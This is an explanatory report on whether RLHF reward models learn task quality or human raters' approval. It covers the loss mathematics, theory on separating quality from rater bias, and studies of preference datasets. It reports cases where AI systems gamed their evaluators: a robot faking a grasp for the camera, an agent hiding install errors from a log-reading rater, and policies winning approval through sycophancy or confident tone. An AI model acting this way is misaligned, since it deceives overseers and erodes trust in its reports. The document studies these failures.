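# Do Reward Models Learn the Task or the Raters' Approval?

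## What a reward model is and what it is trained to predict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as answering a question helpfully or summarising a text well. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the system using the reward model's scores in place of further human judgements. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games and later became a core part of how companies train chatbots.

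OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reports joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Human evaluators judged it from video clips. The robot ended up holding its manipulator between the camera and the object, which the evaluators mistook for a grasp because of the camera's angle. The learning method had worked in the sense that the robot had found a way to earn their approval. The researchers fixed the problem by changing what the evaluators could see, adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

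In the same post, OpenAI describes the learned reward in two ways. It writes that the system "builds a model of the goal of the task", but it also describes bars beside the game videos as showing how much a human evaluator would approve of the current play. Usually the same behaviour achieves the goal and wins approval, but the robot hand won approval without achieving the goal. Language models raise the same problem, because an answer can look right to the person judging it without being right.

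### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models are used because people can't judge all the experience that reinforcement learning needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the research paper behind the OpenAI post, puts that experience at hundreds or thousands of hours. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The robot practised for about 70 hours, and the reward model supplied the judgements between the human comparisons.

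Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure for InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 was the base model, a network that had learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The team first trained it to imitate sample answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Then came the three steps of RLHF:

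1. Collect preference pairs. A person sees one prompt with four to nine answers and ranks them. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one: six pairs from four answers, 36 from nine.
2. Fit the reward model. The team took the imitation-trained GPT-3, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into word predictions, and trained what remained to give a prompt and an answer a single number.
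3. Train the policy, which is the language model that is meant to improve. It writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step used about 31,000 prompts. No human labelled the answers to them, so the reward model's score took the place of a human judgement.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had used the same steps two years earlier to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and they spell out a safeguard that both projects share. The policy does not simply maximise the score r. It maximises

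R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the policy now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability that it gave before this step began. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. One purpose of the penalty, as Stiennon and colleagues explain, is to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those that the reward model saw in training. The designers evidently did not trust the scores on unfamiliar answers.

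### Who the raters are

The raters who compare the answers are mostly paid contractors, and their work has varied a good deal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, answering in three to five seconds on average. Their instructions were to select the clip in which "better things happen". For Atari games, they first had to play the game for five minutes.

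Judging text takes longer. Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For each pair, a rater first wrote down what the two summaries seemed to say, without having seen the Reddit post, and then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of weight, with no hard rules for trading one off against another. For summaries of book passages, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports about 2.5 minutes of reading and 1.5 minutes per comparison, usually with three comparisons to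 a passage. A rater can check a summary against the passage in that time, but checking a medical or legal claim with no source at hand is harder.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after screening them on how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. When the raters labelled the reward model's training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The team reversed this order for the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The published instructions for the evaluations also warn against overly long or rambling answers, which is relevant to any finding that a reward model gives high scores to length.

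The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons were labeled by only one rater. A typical label is therefore one person's choice, and a second trained rater would disagree with it more than a quarter of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

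These cases date from 2017 to 2022, and much less is public about current practice. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, under contracts in which vendor and buyer agree on long, detailed instructions. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods for collecting it. Many teams also use preference labels from other AI models, and the proportion of human to AI labels in the newest systems is unknown.

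### What the loss measures

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Here the gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater chooses one answer over the other:

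P(A chosen over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns a gap of zero into one half. For each preference pair the reward model then incurs the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still presents the Bradley–Terry formula as the usual starting point.

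If a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and training widens the gap. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of about 0.27 when the rater chooses A and 0.73 when the rater chooses B.

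If 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 choose A while 27 choose B, the two pulls cancel (73 × 0.27 ≈ 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1.0, which is approximately the log odds of a rater choosing A, log(73/27). The loss therefore trains the model to predict how often raters choose A over B. Stiennon and colleagues likewise describe their reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one, "as judged by our labelers".

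Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, response A is a fluent paragraph that names Sydney, and response B is the single word "Canberra". If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the loss for this pair is lowest when A scores about one point above B. The label records which response a rater chose, and the formula has no term for correctness. Correctness affects the loss only to the extent that raters know the right answer and choose accordingly.

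A high score does not by itself show that an answer is good. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written sample answers averaged zero. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong.

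Developers can train a reward model on correctness by changing the labels. An outcome reward model, which some teams use for mathematics, is trained on solutions labeled 1 if they reached the correct answer and 0 if they did not, so the labels don't depend on raters' preferences. Developers can also build preference pairs automatically, with a verified solution as the chosen answer and a failed one as the rejected answer. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same, but the label now records which solution was correct instead of which one a rater preferred. The source of the labels affects what a reward model learns to predict at least as much as the formula does.

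*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) makes some allowance for mistaken raters. Its formula assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. For the pair above, this would lower the predicted probability from 0.73 to about 0.71. The losses that Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues report have no such term. The adjustment covers only random mistakes, so it doesn't help when evaluators all see a grasp where there is none.

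### Two kinds of error

This report distinguishes task quality (how well an answer does what the prompt calls for), approval (what raters choose), and the score that the reward model gives. Rater error is a systematic gap between task quality and approval, as in the case of the robot hand. Fitting error is a gap between approval and the reward model's prediction of it.

The same is probably true of a case from OpenAI's first experiments with summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the trained model mostly copied whole sentences out of the source text. Raters preferred its output to summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. They also preferred a trivial method that copies the first three sentences. The researchers described a "mismatch" between the quality they had wanted and what the raters judged,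 and suggested that raters who mainly check for copying can work quickly. A more charitable explanation is that the raters may have chosen the copies because they cared most about accuracy. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers found 29 of 30 news summaries from this model accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained only on human-written summaries.

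Whether a rater judged a summary wrongly depends on whose judgement is the standard. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. On a subset of pairs, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Rater error is therefore harder to define for a summary or a joke than for arithmetic or the capital of Australia. The best evidence on whether reward models learn the task or the raters' approval will come from tasks with answers that someone can check.

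Rater error and fitting error can be hard to tell apart, as when a reward model gives long answers high scores. The raters may like length for its own sake, in which case the model has learned their preference accurately. Or they may like informative answers, which tend to be long in the training data, and the model has learned to reward length instead. The second case is a fitting error, but on most pairs both explanations predict the same scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes length bias as high scores for long answers regardless of how helpful they are, which covers both cases. Sometimes the longer answer is also better. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5%, but they point out that the right length depends on how one wants to trade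 coverage against concision.

Pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer can help separate fitting error from the raters' taste for length. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembles a test set from a public collection of 140,000 human preference votes, keeping pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the human chose the shorter one. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher on such a pair has failed to predict the human's choice, so the raters' taste for length alone cannot explain the error. But if a pair has only one vote, that vote may be a minority one. A reward model that correctly predicts that 60% of people would choose the longer answer will look wrong whenever the voter was among the other 40%. A test set picked by outcome will therefore overstate fitting error by some amount.

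### Three readings

On the most favourable reading, a reward model learns the task. Raters try to judge quality, and their individual quirks differ and partly cancel, so their preferences across tens of thousands of pairs mostly reflect quality. The base model has also been trained on enough text to recognise a good answer.

The rival reading is that a reward model is a model of the raters. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He argued that it gives high scores to the kinds of answer raters seem to like, which is only a proxy for solving the problem, and that the policy soon learns to game it. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and the researchers themselves, and that the instructions and the setting of a paid job had shaped those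 preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the same rater's choices also shift with the conditions of the work.

A third reading is that a reward model's scores reflect a mixture of task quality, the raters' tastes, accidents of the data, and biases inherited from the base model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) offers some evidence of such accidents. It compares reward models' scores with how likely particular language models would be to write the text, and finds correlations that account for about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average and 4 to 16% for individual models. One explanation is that the reward models have learned to recognise the style of the language models that wrote much of their training data. However, the average effect is small, and a correlation could also arise if those language models wrote better answers.

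The readings make different predictions in three situations.

| | The raters change | The raters are systematically wrong | The answer is unlike the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model of the task | Scores barely move, if both groups are competent | The correct answer still tends to score higher | Scores still follow quality |
| Model of the raters | Scores move towards the new group's choices | Scores repeat the error | Scores match what the raters would choose if asked |
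| Mixture | Scores move in part, and some of what remains comes from the base model | Scores repeat some errors, most easily those tied to visible features such as length | Scores may follow neither |

The middle column matters most, because the first two readings agree where raters are right. Enduro, a car-racing game, gives a mild example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, although the game gives points only for passing. The system trained on their choices did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real game score. The reward model had followed the raters where they departed from the official goal, and in this case that helped. A defender of the task reading has to argue that, in a case like the Sydney answer, the reward model would instead depart from its own labels. This is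 possible, because "prefer the correct answer" may be a simpler rule than "prefer the correct answer except where raters fall for a fluent one", and a network with limited data may learn the simpler rule. But that would be an error in fitting the labels that happens to cancel the raters' error, and the loss does nothing to encourage it.

If scores hardly change when a new group of raters supplies the labels, both groups may have judged well, or both may be swayed by confident prose, so changing raters gives weaker evidence than it seems to. The clearest early support for the mixture reading comes from unfamiliar answers. When the 2017 team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal of Pong. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence.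 The instructions had told raters that knocking the ball past the opponent is good, so a rater comparing such a rally with a scored point would have chosen the point. The reward model had therefore misrepresented both the goal of the game and the raters' preferences.

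## What theory says preference labels can identify

A reward model can score answers wrongly because it was trained on too few comparisons. Theorists avoid that problem by assuming unlimited comparisons and a network flexible enough to give any answer any score, and then ask what the best-fitting scores would be. These assumptions favour the reward model, so any ambiguity that remains comes from the labels.

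### Quality and bias in one sum

The loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who make that choice, as in the earlier case of 73 raters in 100. Under these assumptions, the best fit therefore reproduces the raters' choice probabilities on every pair, whatever their reasons for choosing. Suppose that these probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some utility u, a number for how strongly an answer appeals to raters. The fitted score for an answer y to a prompt x is then

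r(x, y) = u(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt and cancels out of every comparison. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same result for a wider family of choice formulas, of which Bradley–Terry is one member.

Now write the raters' utility as task quality q plus a bias b, which stands for everything else that moves their choices:

u(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y)

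For any function h of the prompt and the answer, let q′ = q + h and b′ = b − h. Then q′ + b′ = q + b, so every choice probability stays the same, and any given set of labels is as likely under the new split as under the old one. Setting h = b leaves the raters with no bias, h = −q makes their choices unrelated to quality, and h = −2q means the answers we took to be bad are the good ones. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because labels only provide information about the sum.

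The reward model learns u without separating q from the rest of it, and developers who train a policy on the score treat u as if it were q. Any repair that uses only the preference labels has the same problem, because someone has to decide which part of the score to subtract using information beyond the labels.

Suppose raters give an answer 1.0 for being correct and 0.8 for each unit of confident tone. A correct but hedged answer has utility 1.0 and a wrong answer with one unit of confidence has 0.8, so the correct answer wins with probability σ(0.2), or about 0.55. If a policy learns to double the confidence of its wrong answers, their utility rises to 1.6, and the correct hedged answer wins with probability σ(−0.6), or about 0.35. Above 1.25 units of confidence, the wrong answer is more likely to win. A policy that can't work out the right answer can therefore still win more comparisons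 by sounding more confident. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly would nevertheless pass many tests, since it predicts that raters choose the correct answer 73% of the time when two answers are equally confident.

One developer may regard the whole 0.8 as bias. Another may count 0.3 of it as quality, because they think a plain, committed answer serves readers better. Both predict 0.55 and 0.35, so no comparison will settle their disagreement.

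Even a small bias can affect the scores. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a shift in choice probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.12 to the fitted score gap between the two answers. Such a shift doesn't average out if it always goes in the same direction on a given type of prompt and is shared by raters who work under the same conditions.

Shapira and colleagues work out what kind of rater bias leads to one fault, sycophancy. They take prompts in which the user states a false belief, and pair answers that agree with it with answers that correct it. They then average, over all pairs, the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when this average is above zero. Raters can usually prefer agreement without meeting this condition,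 because the strength of their preferences also matters. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average. When the formula describes the raters only approximately, Shapira and colleagues show only that agreeing answers score higher on average if the raters' tilt towards agreement is large compared with the error of the fit.

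### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

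In the earlier example, 73 in 100 raters choose a fluent paragraph naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra". They may want correct answers but be misled by fluency, they may want fluent prose and care little whether the capital is right, or they may want wrong answers and be fairly good at spotting them. The last explanation is absurd, but the labels do not rule it out.

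Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation also fails to identify what a person wants, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Among the shortest descriptions are a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, and a perfectly rational person who wants to act exactly as they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so someone who pursues R with a few biases is about as simple to describe as someone who wants the opposite of R and goes about it almost entirely backwards.

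One weakness of the argument is that it depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. Another is that the claim that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the silly ones is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. They also concede that people constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another and often agree. They explain this agreement by shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable that did not come from observing behaviour.

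Standard RLHF also makes an assumption of this type. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters tend to choose the answer they value more and make only random mistakes. Because this model of raters doesn't allow for systematic errors, RLHF attributes any systematic pattern in their choices to the reward.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one, and proposes active intervention to tell them apart. For a reward model, the equivalent might be to give the raters a reference book and see whether they switch to "Canberra". If they do, it is natural to conclude that they wanted a correct answer all along. This assumes that informed choices are a better guide to what people want than uninformed ones, but few people would dispute that.

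### Raters who disagree

The results so far treat the raters as one person with one utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) drop that assumption in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

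Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest fitted score because everyone ranks it above C. On average, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. With A's score set to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Probability under the best fit |
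| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the middle column, even though each group of raters is perfectly consistent. The fitted scores reverse the A–B preference because doing so matches the other two comparisons more closely. They also depend on how often the developers collect each pair. If the developers collect A–B pairs more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A moves into first place, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The ranking in this case therefore doesn't purely reflect the raters' preferences, let alone the task.

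Putting B first may not be a mistake. B is nobody's last choice, and it is better on average if the majority only slightly prefers A while the minority finds A useless. If the majority strongly prefers A and the minority hardly cares, A is better on average. The labels are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average utility across raters. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score this information lower, which is a small convenience to most customers and a serious loss to the few who need the money.

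They also found the effect in real data, using a public set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. This fell to 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for a model trained on both. The 25% figure describes neither set of raters, because the combined model merged two different questions into one score without information about which question the rater had answered.

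### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who have no odd tastes or disagreements can still go wrong because they don't see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who knows what they want and makes only random mistakes, but judges from partial observations. If the rater saw everything, unlimited comparisons would determine the true value of each course of events up to a constant. A rater who sees only part of it has to guess the rest, and chooses according to the value they expect given what they see. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always looks the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater, which may not be the best policy. In the notation used above, the bias b is the difference between how good the behaviour looks and how good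 it is.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and a second package, CUDA, on a user's computer, and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the package or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater is too trusting, hiding errors becomes the highest-scoring behaviour, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The case resembles the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, except that here the agent controls what information is missing from the log.

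Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed output, which the rater would rather not read. A rater who suspects failure when the log shows nothing trains the agent to print the detailed log every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up some real quality to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and none of the truly best policies would have looked best to the rater, the selected policy has at least one of these two faults.

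Developers who knew exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log could sometimes correct for this. In the second example, they could recover the true values from the rater's choices and known beliefs. They could not do so in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so developers can never infer separate values for those two cases from the choices. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. These are toy problems with a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers specified themselves, and nobody has such a description of a real contractor's beliefs.

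### Predicting judges and representing them

All of these results support the weak claim that, on answers like those in its training data, a good reward model predicts what raters will approve of, including what they approve of by mistake. The mathematics doesn't support the stronger claim that the reward model contains some representation of human judges and works out what they would think. A network could fit the tone example without representing a person, by detecting correctness and confidence and adding the two with weights of 1.0 and 0.8.

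On ordinary answers, nobody could tell a network that simply adds up features from one that simulates a rater, but the two would score some strange answers differently. A real rater might find an answer with five units of confidence ridiculous. A network that simulated raters well would then mark it down, while one that adds up features would give it a very high score. In this respect, a reward model could be *less* dangerous if the strong claim were true.

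Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center state the contrast most clearly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the security camera will show. A second part, the reporter, reads the first network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in training. A "direct translator" puts the first network's information about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both have the same loss if the labels contain no mistakes, but if a person ever mislabels a case, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake.

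The translator and the simulator give different answers when a thief has replaced the camera's view with a picture of the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that the footage is then identical to footage of a safe vault, so the simulator gives the same answer it would give for a safe vault, while the translator's answer changes.

That report is about a model, the reporter, that is supposed to answer questions with facts. Copying human beliefs would be a failure for the reporter, but it is what a reward model's loss encourages, since a reward model is trained to predict people's choices. The imagined vault system also includes a separate model that predicts how people will rate the footage, which is much closer to a reward model. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter because they don't expect that model to detect tampering that its human judges would miss.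 They are deliberately looking for worst cases, and they argue only that a network could become a human simulator, not that it will.

A language model can copy errors faithfully and still represent the truth internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the models' internal activations. The probes could usually recover the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one, especially in the middle layers. This is less surprising than it may sound, because the models had learned both behaviours and switched between them on a cue. The experiment also did not test reward models. If they too represent the truth even when their scores are wrong, that is of little use to the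 policy, which receives only the score.

### The case for learning the task

The non-identifiability argument shows only that preference labels alone cannot separate quality from bias. There are three good reasons to think that a reward model could still end up tracking the task: it starts from a base model that has already learned a great deal from text, its labels come from many people, and some developers also have other kinds of labels.

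A reward model can be more accurate than its raters. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, and the errors are unrelated to what the answers are like. A reward model that learns this 73% preference rate will score the better answer higher every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their true average utility if the errors average zero, are independent from one answer to the next, and have the same distribution for every answer. Careless clicking also does little harm. If a tenth of all choices are coin flips and the developers compare all pairs equally often, every answer's win rate moves towards one half by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

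The condition that every answer has the same distribution of errors is hard to meet. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave answers values between 0 and 1, but for those above 0.8 the rater perceived either double the value or zero, with equal chance. Although these errors average zero, an answer worth 0.9 wins only half its comparisons, the same as an answer the rater always values at 0.4, and the fitted scores followed the win rates. A difficult technical answer that half the raters recognise as excellent and the other half can't follow would be underrated in the same way. When errors lean in one direction, averaging more labels doesn't correct them and may make things worse. In the tone example, 100 labels estimate the 35% figure to within about five percentage points and 10,000 labels to within half a point, but the correct answer loses in both cases.

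The second reason is that quality may be easier to learn than the raters' mistakes. A base model that has learned from chemistry textbooks may already distinguish sound chemistry from nonsense, so training would only have to attach a higher score to sound chemistry. To copy the raters' mistakes, the model would have to learn which misconceptions they hold, and each might appear in only a handful of pairs. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a network would most naturally answer questions by translating what it has already worked out. Their counterexamples, and those in the Alignment Research Center's follow-up, mostly depend on cases where simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. Pretraining also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's result somewhat less of an obstacle. Their observer starts with only behaviour and a preference for short programs, while a base model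 has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people about what they want and what they regard as a mistake. That writing may supply some of the missing normative assumptions.

The argument is strongest for raters' scattered factual errors and weakest for their tastes. Confidence, length and formatting are among the easiest features for a network to detect, and they vary in almost every pair, so a bias towards them may well be simpler to learn than the truth about chemistry. A reward model is therefore likely to resist many of its raters' individual misconceptions but reproduce their preference for a confident tone. Its resistance to misconceptions also weakens as labels accumulate, because with enough data a network must learn the misconceptions too to reach the lowest loss.

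The third reason, and the strongest where it applies, is that labels checked against the facts carry information about q that doesn't pass through the raters' approval, which breaks the tie. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives an example that needs no human judgement. A developer asks a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only, then asks again without the restriction, and labels the first answer as the better response to the restricted prompt. A few lines of code can check the result. In the tone example, suppose checked labels always favour the correct answer, even against a wrong one with twice the confidence. These labels rule out any split in which one unit of confident tone is worth at least half as much as correctness, though they don't settle exactly how much tone should count as quality.

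Extra labels have to be about quality, however. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats a related ambiguity, in which comparisons can't determine both the average appeal of an answer and how much that appeal varies. Adding two labels per answer, each recording whether it clears a set threshold, is enough to determine both. But if the same raters supply those labels, the labels describe the raters' approval more fully, with quality and bias still added together.

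A developer also needs enough checked labels. If they are mixed with ordinary preference labels, the reward model isn't told which are which, so each label's origin becomes hidden context and the model fits the average. When only 35% of raters choose the correct, hedged answer over the very confident wrong one, checked labels have to make up about 23% of the labels on such pairs before the correct answer gets the higher score. A developer can produce that many automatically for arithmetic or code, but would need experts for medical advice. For a letter of condolence, there may be nothing to check the raters against.

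## What human raters choose

Preference labels record which kinds of answer people choose, but we can't tell from the labels alone whether those choices reflect quality or bias. Several research teams have studied the labels before any reward model learns from them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven public datasets for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They report most of their results on five. In LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), website visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from the previous section, paid crowd workers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmfulness. For PRISM and Community Alignment, people started conversations about values with language models and compared the answers. The fifth dataset records which replies Reddit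 users preferred.

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a stock of 32 features, using only about four at a time.
3. Have a language model read five pairs on which a feature is strong and describe the feature in words. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match.
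4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choices from the feature and from length.

The regression has the form

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is positive when answer A has more of the feature than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers then calculate how much an answer's predicted win rate differs between pairs where it has more of the feature and pairs where it has less, with the difference in length held fixed. An effect of +19 points means, roughly, that an answer wins 59.5% of the time when it has more of the feature than its rival and 40.5% when it has less.

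The features predict raters' choices fairly well. On average, their improvement over guessing is about two thirds that of a reward model built on a small Llama model. Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features active on that pair of answers, compared with 33% for random features.

Movva and colleagues left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions. They expected correctness to dominate raters' choices there, and embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore describe what people like in answers to open questions, and don't show how much correctness people would give up for those qualities.

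### Different datasets, different tastes

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
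| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Across the datasets, raters prefer direct, on-topic answers, and they prefer structured formatting to plain prose. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of those raters prefer paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets.

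Raters in different datasets disagree most clearly about refusals. Arena voters dislike them more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues found there. In the pairs they read, answers that correctly refused toxic requests lost to answers that often supplied the unsafe material. HH-RLHF raters have the opposite preference, and an answer that goes along with a violent or illegal request lowers its win rate by 14 points. A flippant joke in place of advice raises the win rate on Reddit and in Arena but lowers it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters also strongly prefer an informal tone, which PRISM raters dislike more than any other feature in the comparison.

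Some of these differences probably arise because people were choosing for different purposes. Arena voters choose for themselves, and someone who has asked for explicit material may well prefer an answer that provides it. In part of HH-RLHF, raters picked the more harmful answer, and the dataset counts the other one as preferred. A reward model trained on a mix of these datasets learns an average that may not match either group's preferences, as happened when Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

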